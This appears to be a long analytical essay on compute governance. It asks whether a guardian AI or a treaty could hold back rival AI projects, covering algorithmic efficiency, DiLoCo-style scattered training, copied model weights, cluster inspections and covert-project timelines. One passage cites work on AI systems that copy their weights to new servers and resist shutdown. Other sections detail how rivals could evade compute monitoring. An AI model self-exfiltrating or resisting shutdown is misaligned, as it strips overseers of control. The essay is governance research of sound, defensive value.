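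A single number for training compute may also fail to show where a model's ability comes from. Training usually begins with predicting text and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149. Estimates of r based only on text prediction, including the historical figure of 3, leave out such gains.

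Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The final training run comes after a long series of experiments, and Anthropic used far more chips to find its efficient methods than it needed for the final run. A rival would need either a large stock of chips for its own experiments or access to someone else's results.

Plan A would publish those results. BackslashN points out that this is safe only if inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use the research, and worries that some unmonitored clusters are already large enough or soon will be. Nesov replies that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods save a factor of about 3, so a rival with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. The real figures are secret. By the same reasoning, another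 factor of 3 would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How low the requirement could go

Some ways of saving compute have obvious limits. Byrnes observes that a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed, and that a number can't take up less than one bit. But nobody has proved that a dangerous AI needs some minimum amount of compute, so the best available benchmark is the human brain, an existing intelligent system.

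*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses several methods to estimate the answer. One counts the signals passed between brain cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 connections between cells, called synapses, and each passes on roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method uses the physical limit on how much information a device running on the brain's 20 watts can erase each second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%.

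Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed is about the speed of one H100, so a single chip could run a system as capable as a person. At that speed, a brain would use roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP over twenty years of growing up and learning (about 630 million seconds). That is below the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about fifteen months. With Carlsmith's lower figure of 10^13 FLOP per second, the total falls to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, too little for the treaty to require even supervision.

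Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. The learning calculation also leaves out evolution, which over hundreds of millions of years shaped the brain that does the learning. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. That is far too little to store what an adult knows, but it could hold an excellent learning method, which a rival would lack. However, the brain shows only how much computation is enough, and a well-designed machine might need less.

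Even if experts trusted an estimate of the minimum compute needed for dangerous AI, it might later be overturned. For about 25 years, many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved claim that solving a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. As Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof found by AI. The refutation doesn't directly reduce the compute needed to train a neural network, because training mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, not solving logic puzzles. But the hypothesis had much more theoretical support than the belief that dangerous AI needs a large data center.

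### The argument for a new paradigm

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the compute a rival needs could drop suddenly. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that today's language models are not the kind of AI that will surpass humans. He expects that a system that learns more like the brain's cortex will, though nobody yet knows how to build one. Language models get much of their ability by imitating huge amounts of human writing, but people invented language and science with nobody to imitate. He takes this as evidence that a fairly simple learning method can do the same. In his 2026 piece, he adds that such a system would need very little compute to reach human-level general intelligence from scratch, if its programmers implemented it efficiently.

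If Byrnes is right, most estimates of r are irrelevant because they measure improvements to only one kind of AI. With the new kind, the compute a rival needs could fall below the guardian's threshold in a single step. Reviewing the code on monitored chips would not help, because the rival could develop the new kind on hidden chips.

An enormous industry has searched for better methods without finding this one, which is some evidence against it. But the companies have mostly looked for ways to improve the systems they already sell. AI researchers could have made a similar objection to neural networks in 2005, when most of the field was working on other methods.

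A better reply is that a new method rarely works efficiently at first. If the first version used 1,000 times more compute than necessary, the rival would need a large data center until it found many further improvements. Byrnes describes two schools of thought on this. One holds that researchers soon get close to the best possible efficiency for whatever they are trying to do. The other holds that thousands of person-years of work remain, which would improve efficiency by several powers of ten.

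Byrnes belongs to the first school and cites language models as support. He estimates that better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and one correction to how developers sized their models. He admits that the analogy is weak evidence and that he has not checked other cases. Image recognition points somewhat the other way. Ho and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the compute needed to match the leading program of 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019, a substantial saving, though it took seven years and includes the switch to newer network designs.

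Controlling chips would still have some value even if the new paradigm arrived. On Carlsmith's central estimate, sixteen H100s could run about sixteen human-level minds at human speed, though his range allows anything from less than one such mind to 1,600. A guardian with most of the world's chips could run millions of copies of itself. A small group of human-level minds might not be very dangerous to such a guardian, but they could become dangerous by improving their own design until they were smarter than it. A guardian with a capability cap could not improve itself in response.

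## Scattered training and copied models

A guardian that watches only large data centers could miss a rival that spreads its training over many small sites, or one that skips training and runs a copy of somebody else's model. Scattered training still takes a large number of chips, but a copied model can run on very few.

### Why training usually happens in one place

In the usual training method, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. Each group processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results, so that every copy changes identically, and start on the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips in frontier training exchange updates several times a second.

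Over home internet connections, the chips would spend almost all their time waiting. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the delay for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take some 5,000 years.

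Big companies can link their data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI and Google have already trained frontier models at several sites, and that others will do the same because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, though Epoch expects developers to build bigger single sites first. This kind of distributed training poses little problem for a guardian because every site is enormous, but small sites with ordinary connections are much harder to find.

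### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, makes the exchanges rare. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for many steps, sometimes as many as 500.
3. Each site sends only its net change, the difference between its old weights and its new ones.
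4. The system averages the changes, updates the shared weights, and sends them back to every site.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three sites lower it to 0.90, 0.92 and 0.97. The average change is −0.07, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.93. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. In the DiLoCo paper's experiments, this worked much better than plain averaging.

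In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60. Chips that exchange after every step spend only 6.25% of their time training. If they exchange after every 500 steps instead, they train for 2,000 seconds between exchanges, or about 97% of the time.

The drawback is that the copies of the model at different sites diverge while they train separately, so averaging their changes is less useful than computing one change jointly. This loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI, citing a study of how DiLoCo scales, says that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a run in one data center to reach the same performance.

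The loss seems to shrink as models get larger, and in some experiments DiLoCo did better than ordinary training. But most of the evidence comes from small tests. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) bases its main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolates them to as many as 250 times more copies.

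### Training that survives the loss of a site

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready and counts more heavily those from sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out can fetch the current weights when it returns.

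The new method matched ordinary training in tests on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The researchers also simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight independent groups of chips, 88% of the computing time was useful, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four U.S. regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

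Google designed the system to cope with breakdowns, but it would cope with police raids in the same way. If a rival had eight equal sites and a guardian shut one down, training would continue at about seven eighths of its previous speed. The system can also combine different generations of chips, which Rahman points out would let a rival add old, unregistered chips to newer ones. These are inferences from tests in Google's own data centers, where nobody was trying to hide anything and the connections were much faster than home connections.

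### Models trained over the internet

Several groups have trained models over the public internet. The table compares the compute they used with the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and with 10^26 FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the treaty's limit | Factor below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% | 1,700 |
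| Consilience | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 | 30% | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% | 210 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Up to 20 sites took part in each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model. Each site sent only about one value in 64, rounded to two bits, and saved what it left out for later rounds. This made each exchange 146 times smaller. Because the sites also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, total traffic was about 4,400 times less than if they had sent everything after every step.

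Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed. Software tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and rejected work that looked faulty or copied. A rival could therefore use chips owned by people it didn't know or trust, though an open invitation would make the project hard to keep secret.

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama, but did worse on some tests of common sense. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

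A later project, Orion-100B, has more weights than Covenant-72B but used much less hardware. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it an "early pretraining run" and reports that it trained at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced, but the run used only 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At the reported efficiency of about 30%, those chips would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's training compute.

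In December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The compute used was growing about 20-fold a year for internet training and about 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the projects could gather enough chips this decade.

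That is reassuring for a guardian that only wants to keep rivals away from the frontier, but much less so for one enforcing a strict limit, because volunteers have already done about half as much training as the treaty would allow. Their sites had eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is also close to the size that anyone could keep without registering.

### What limits scattered training

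Scattered training is limited partly by the memory at each site, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full copy of the model. Small sites can therefore only train small models, and a rival with many of them would have to keep training a small model long after a larger one would have made better use of the compute. In Rahman's simulation of a 10^26 FLOP run on sites no larger than the treaty's sixteen H100s, this wastes so much compute that the model is only as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

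The rival could instead split one copy of the model between sites, as Orion-100B does. Each site handles some of the layers and passes its results to the next. This suits large models, because doubling the width of a model roughly quadruples the calculation but only doubles the traffic. But the sites have to compress these results, and the compression errors add up. In Rahman's pessimistic case, splitting a model into eight stages wastes 44% of the compute.

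Slow connections also make scattered training much more expensive. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. At 100 megabits, the hardware for a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost only $1.6 million.

The estimates for very large runs are uncertain. Rahman estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 4,700 small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used a modified version of Rahman's simulator, assumed faster connections, and estimated about 300. Their estimates for 10^25 FLOP at the same connection speed nearly agree.

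The rival also has to find the chips. At the end of 2025, the largest single data center held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world's total. Most of the rest was in other large data centers, which a guardian could also watch. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how much computing power a scattered network could gather. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, a rate that would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and that much money would pay for an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

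Neither network closely resembles a covert project, because both recruited openly. Kryś and colleagues also warn that Folding@home's speed does not translate directly into AI training, which is a different kind of work. They emphasize that DiLoCo and similar methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce the amount they need. A guardian that knew where nearly all the chips were would therefore still have considerable power over a rival that scattered its training.

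### Limiting memory and inspecting small sites

Rahman recommends requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The draft treaty that Parshall uses includes this limit. It would burden honest owners little, because ordinary workstations and eight-chip H100 servers fall below it. Rahman estimates that the limit would make a run of 10^25 FLOP about 50% more expensive for a rival, and that matching the quality of the model would take about five times as many sites.

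Parshall's results suggest that the memory limit has little effect on small runs and a huge effect on very large ones. The table assumes that each site has the computing power of sixteen H100s and a connection of 1 gigabit per second. The last column shows how many random inspections a year are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites needed without a memory limit | Sites needed with the limit | Inspections a year with the limit |
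|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 15 | 21,209 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 298 | 1,172 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 33,838 | 10 |

The inspectors would look for small clusters hidden inside larger businesses. A cluster of sixteen H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which would usually stand out on its own meter. British Columbia's power company has found similar loads. It searched for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at an estimated 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as one of these clusters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. But if the cluster shares a meter with a business that uses at least five times as much power, Parshall assumes that nobody would notice it. About 235,000 American sites use that much power.

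Scattering makes random inspection more effective, because a rival with more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the inspection numbers in the table are feasible. Random inspection is much less feasible at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Rahman estimates that a rival would then need only two sites, so by the same calculation inspectors would have to visit about 91,000 businesses a year.

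Even these figures hold only if every inspection of the right building finds the chips, nobody falsifies the meter readings, and the rival uses the American grid. All three conditions may fail in a country whose government is helping the rival. Finding one site would also not stop the others, so Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once.

### Smaller clusters, network limits and traffic monitoring

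The guardian could also lower the number of chips that anyone may keep without registering. If it reduced the limit from sixteen H100s to four, a rival would need at least four times as many sites for the same computing power. But an eight-chip server is ordinary equipment, and universities and small companies would have to register theirs. Barnett warns that a lower limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

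Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail to find sites that are training together. Most traffic is encrypted, and Rahman estimates that a site in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP could use less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American home. Rahman rates the effectiveness of such monitoring as very low. Capping everyone's internet speed would hurt a rival without state support, but it would also hurt everyone else, and Rahman calls the burden extreme.

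Chips could have built-in limits on how fast they communicate with chips outside an approved group. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such limits to become less effective as training needs less communication, and they recommend using them only alongside methods that track total compute.

Cloud companies have a better chance of catching a rival that rents its chips. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one training run between several providers to stay below a compute threshold. The providers might notice if they compared customers' identities, how much data each group of chips sends, and where the data goes. They would have to share information about their customers to do this, and Kryś and colleagues think work on identity checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged model updates only about once every 38 minutes, which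 leaves few exchanges to observe. Ansari adds that software for recognizing AI training becomes less accurate when training is spread across providers.

Rahman has more confidence in chip registries and whistleblowers. A registry suits this problem because scattered training is inefficient and so needs more chips than training in a data center. Scattered training also needs more people, which means more potential whistleblowers. Parshall estimates that each sixteen-chip site would need a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 sites would keep at least one or two people busy with repairs alone. Electricians and staff at the host businesses might also notice the unusual equipment. Rahman expects both registries and whistleblowers to work less well against states.

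### Why a copied model needs so few chips

All these measures depend on the rival having to train its own model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, because training processes an enormous amount of text while a running copy produces only a few words at a time. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and producing a token takes about two. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as producing 3.3 trillion. A single copy producing 100 tokens a second would take about a thousand years to use that much compute.

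Memory is therefore often the main obstacle to running a model. The weights of a leading open model, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte, so they would fit in the memory of the sixteen H100s that the treaty lets anyone keep. Kryś and colleagues note that an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights.

A rival who copies a model but has only a few chips can't run it at the original developer's scale. If each copy needs sixteen H100s, a developer with 100,000 could run 6,250 copies, while a rival with sixteen could run one. Kryś and colleagues point out that running open models on a large scale also requires expensive chips, which are usually in big data centers. If the danger came from millions of AI workers, controlling those data centers would still prevent most of it.

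That protection is weaker if one copy can do serious harm. A model might give a small group the expertise to make a biological weapon, for example, or automate the search for better algorithms, which particularly worries Barnett.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If a company trained a dangerous model and then agreed to delete it, inspectors could watch the company erase its disks but could not confirm that no other copy existed. Nuclear inspectors who see a kilogram of plutonium destroyed know that there is a kilogram less of it, but deleting one copy of a model leaves any others intact.

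Ordinary training makes this worse because developers run many copies of the weights on different chips and save the model repeatedly, which leaves many versions to account for even before anyone tries to steal one. Barnett notes that even tamper-proof training records might miss a copy, because someone could work out the weights from signals that leak from the hardware. The developer would be best placed to do this. Someone might also have copied the model before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

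A guardian would have the same difficulty, since it could not search every storage device in the world. It might do better if the weights had leaked to only a few people and it reached them before they shared copies, but it could never be sure that they hadn't shared any. If the developer had published the weights, thousands of people might have them.

The most advanced open models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months. So if the first dangerous model were closed, a guardian would have little time to stop someone from publishing a similar one. It could forbid publication, but a scattered network might keep producing open models after the large companies had stopped. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training could spread AI capabilities especially widely if the companies that now publish their weights stop doing so.

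A future model might also copy itself. Barnett discusses AI systems that could obtain computing power, move their weights to new servers and resist attempts to shut them down. He cites a RAND report that considers responses as extreme as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, but he thinks even these might not be enough.

Someone could copy the guardian AI itself. A rival that stole the weights of Goertzel's Nanny, for example, might gain an equally intelligent AI and could then try to remove its capability cap. Without large data centers, the rival could run only a limited number of copies, but the guardian would have lost the advantage in intelligence that Goertzel relies on.

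### What remains for a guardian that controls only large sites

A guardian that controls only large sites can make a rival's scattered training project less efficient, but it cannot shut the project down. To do that, it would need to know where the chips were, even when they were in groups of sixteen or fewer. The guardian still has some protection because large training runs need many chips. A company that wanted to do 10^26 FLOP in secret would have to buy and maintain thousands of chips at well over a hundred sites, though one that wanted only 10^24 FLOP might manage with a few dozen chips.

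Once a model has been copied, controlling large sites can only limit how many copies run. If even one copy were too dangerous, the guardian would have to watch every cluster that could run the model. Barnett expects this to be much harder than preventing the training, and possibly prohibitively difficult. The guardian should therefore use its control of large data centers before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

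A rival could also combine the two routes by copying an open model and scattering only the training that improves it. Reinforcement learning suits this because the model can make about a thousand attempts at tasks for each change to its weights. Many small sites can run the attempts and send back only the text and scores. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 contributing machines and starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights.

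INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that scattered training would give a rival a dangerous model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattered training may not have been the cause. But the experiment showed that a developer can skip the most compute-intensive stage of training by starting from an open model, and can spread much of the rest over ordinary internet connections. If open models were already close to dangerous, a guardian that waited for a large new training run might never see one.

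## How long a hidden project could be held back

A rival that trains its own model on hidden chips needs enough of them to finish in a reasonable time, and better algorithms reduce that number every year. The number of chips needed and the rate at which it falls give a rough estimate of how long a guardian could hold such a rival back.

### A model of the delay

The number of chips N needed for a training run of D FLOP in time T is

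N = D / (f × u × T)

where f is the speed of one chip and u is the share of that speed the run actually uses. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% use, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would therefore keep about 8,000 H100-equivalents busy for a year.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the same capability needs only N / r^t chips after t years. A rival with M hidden chips has enough of them after

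t = ln(N / M) / ln r

years. The table gives the answer for rivals of three sizes. The smallest has sixteen H100s, which Scher and colleagues' treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored.

| Hidden H100s | r = 1.9 | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.7 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 6.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
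| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

These are the times when the rival could start a year-long training run, so the model would be finished a year later. If r is very high, the rival would finish sooner by waiting a little longer and training for less time. With sixteen chips and an r of 60, the fastest plan would be to wait about 1.9 years and then train for three months, because better methods would reduce the computation needed faster than the chips could perform it.

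The size of the hidden cluster matters less than the rate of progress, because the formula takes the logarithm of the size. At an r of 3, cutting the permitted cluster from sixteen H100s to four would gain a guardian about 1.3 years. Keeping the limit at sixteen but slowing progress from an r of 3 to 1.5 would increase the delay from 5.7 years to about 15. So a guardian would gain more from slowing algorithmic research than from looking for smaller clusters, if it could slow the research at all.

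Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They note that if r is 3, inspectors have to cut the minimum size of cluster they monitor to a third each year to keep the same control over AI capabilities. A minimum of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three.

### What the model leaves out

The formula counts only the final training run. If a rival's failed experiments used nine times as much compute as that run, the rival would need ten times the chips. That would delay it by about two years at an r of 3, but by only seven months at an r of 60.

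It also leaves out data and talent, both of which should slow a hidden project down. A new network design is easy to copy from a paper, but Plan A points out that some advances are harder to copy, such as huge libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and software designed around particular chips. A small secret team might have to rebuild all of these itself. Nobody has a good estimate of how long this would take.

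Chips wear out too, and a rival that can't buy replacements might lose most of its stock within several years. Whether this holds the rival back depends on r. Suppose it loses 90% of its chips in five years. At an r of 3, its methods improve 243-fold over those five years, so its remaining chips can train a model that would have needed 24 times its original stock at the start. At an r of 1.5, its methods improve less than eightfold, and the rival ends up slightly worse off than when it began.

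Other omissions make the guardian's position look better than it is. In the model, progress is smooth, but a single invention can save a lot of compute at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at an r of 3. A jump like that would bring every date in the table forward without warning, whereas steady progress would give a guardian time to see that its limits were becoming too loose. A rival might also start from an existing open model and then need much less than D.

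The biggest unknown is D, the amount of training that makes a model dangerous, and 10^26 FLOP is only a convenient figure. At an r of 3, a tenfold error in D moves the date by 2.1 years. A rival with sixteen chips would have enough in about ten years if a dangerous model took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, or in a year and a half if it took 10^24.

Companies already sell models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and none has caused a global catastrophe, so training a model that could directly cause one probably takes more compute than that. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a model that causes such harm, or if someone could modify it to either cause the harm or help build a model that does. The compute threshold under this broader definition is presumably lower, and he warns that people may discover it only after passing it.

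### Plan A's covert project

Plan A's deal would begin with a search for existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, investigators would find most of them in very large data centers and trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The paper estimates that this search would account for 98.5% of existing chips. New chips would go only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries at the factories.

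That figure would be hard to achieve. Epoch AI has traced about 78% of AI chips to their owners, and its central estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A expects to lose altogether. But the two governments, unlike Epoch AI, could compel owners to show their records. Many smuggled chips are probably in large data centers that inspectors would find once they had a right to look. Plan A's figure therefore seems possible for two governments that both want the deal to work, but a guardian AI would reach it only if governments gave it the same records and access.

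The small share that stays hidden still amounts to many chips, because Plan A assumes that the world will have roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Share of world compute | What the share represents | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Existing chips that nobody traces | 3 million | 375 |
| 0.5% | Median estimate for a competent Chinese covert project | 1 million | 125 |
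| 0.25% | The covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | About 60 |
| 0.1% | Low end of the 80% range for a Chinese project | 200,000 | 25 |

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the median and adds that an American covert project could probably hide a similar share. The range of 0.1% to 1.4% is for a project that starts diverting chips a year before the deal and avoids giving the other side unambiguous evidence.

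Even the project with 500,000 chips could train about sixty models a year at 10^26 FLOP each. Plan A therefore claims that a covert project would fall far behind everyone else, not that the deal would stop it from training powerful AI.

The argument is mostly about compute for research. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, giving the open companies 200 times as many chips as the covert project. The project could train large models but could test far fewer ideas. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise be about a year away, and the covert project seems to reach superintelligence in about 2044. *Introducing Plan A* likewise says that a rival with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade.

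In the simple model, a project with 1/200 of the compute needs a 200-fold gain in efficiency before it can do in one year what the open companies could have done in a year at the start. For that to take more than ten years, the project's r must average less than 1.7, and for it to take fourteen, r must average about 1.5.

Those rates are below most estimates of past progress, but the past estimates come from an industry with plenty of chips for experiments. Plan A would also deliberately slow research on algorithms, so rates this low are not absurd, though no one has measured them. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

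The authors also expect such a project to be found eventually. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors exist by 2040, as do AI systems that can inspect a secret site without revealing its secrets. Even without these tools, the authors think someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips. A guardian could use the same tools, but it would have to hold out until somebody invented them.

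### Why Plan A prefers compute to algorithms

A covert project could read Plan A's public research, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38% of the open world's progress would reach it. The paper assumes that half of this progress comes from algorithms and data and half from larger training runs. It assumes that 67% of the first half would leak. A covert project could benefit from the larger runs only by stealing the finished weights, and the paper assumes that 10% of that half would leak.

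The authors want progress to come from more chips partly because less of it would leak. By the same arithmetic, only 10% would leak if all progress came from larger training runs, compared with 67% if it all came from algorithms. Extra compute also lets companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as AI systems that reason in plain language people can monitor.

The delay depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress leaks. Suppose the open world's r is 3 and a rival with sixteen chips discovers nothing for itself. If all progress leaks, the rival has enough chips for the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP after 5.7 years. If 67% leaks, it takes 8.4 years. At Plan A's lower leak estimates, it takes 12 years for guarded sites (47%) and 40 years for sealed ones (14%).

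It is too generous to the guardian to assume that the rival discovers nothing, especially now that AI can do some of the research. Still, the difference between 8 years and 40 is large enough that a guardian should think hard before copying Plan A's openness. Plan A can accept the leaks partly because its deal needs to last only about a decade.

The co-author still sees a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the governments to act. That figure allows for the possibility that neither side attempts one. The bigger danger, in the co-author's view, is that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years, with an estimated chance of about 50%.

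The 20% matters more for a guardian with a 200-year term. If the chance of a breach were 20% in every decade, the chance of getting through twenty decades without one would be about 1%. The risk would not stay constant, since detection might improve and algorithms certainly would, but a risk that is tolerable over ten years can make a breach very likely over two hundred.

### Lower limits in the MIRI treaty

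Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, are less willing to rely on a lead over covert projects. Their treaty is meant to keep everyone below the dangerous level, including the companies and governments that obey it. It limits new training to 10^24 FLOP and unmonitored training to 10^22, and it forbids adding more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model, including models trained before the treaty. This last limit is lower than the one for new models because a developer who starts from an existing model has already skipped most of the work. Scher and colleagues chose all three limits cautiously and say they are guesses that governments could revise.

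The limit of sixteen H100s on unmonitored clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. At 40% use, sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, which would deter most people. But the same chips would reach the limit for further training of existing models in six months, and the level that needs approval in eighteen days. The cluster limit therefore protects well against someone training a large model from scratch, but rather weakly against someone improving a model they already have.

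Lower compute limits don't help governments find hidden chips, so they give no protection against a state that hides a large stock of them. If governments traced 98.5% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, about 330,000 would remain hidden. At 40% use, those chips could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in about two hours and perform 10^26 FLOP in nine days. The lower limits do make a violation easier to define and leave less room for legal work that is almost dangerous.

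The treaty therefore depends mostly on detection and the research ban to hold back a hidden state project. If the ban worked, nobody outside the project would be publishing better methods, so the project's r would depend on what its own staff and AI systems could discover. A covert project under Plan A can read everything but has to compete with companies that have 200 times its compute, whereas one under the treaty would soon have better AI than anyone who obeyed the law. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

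Starting the treaty early would help because large secret facilities probably don't exist yet. Governments that come to see superintelligence as a source of power may start to build them.

A state could also violate the rules openly. If it expelled the inspectors, it would still have its monitored data centers, and with a million H100-equivalents it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the chips and factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would end the safe use of existing AI, and they hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough. A guardian that controlled the chips' licenses could stop the violator's computation only if the violator had not already removed the licensing locks.

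### The argument over Kaplan's figures

Kaplan's disclosure about how little compute most Claude models took started an argument about whether either scheme could still work. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter, 2001zhaozhao, replied that the news meant frontier models take less compute than people thought and algorithmic advances come more easily. If so, covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, and the pause can't last as long.

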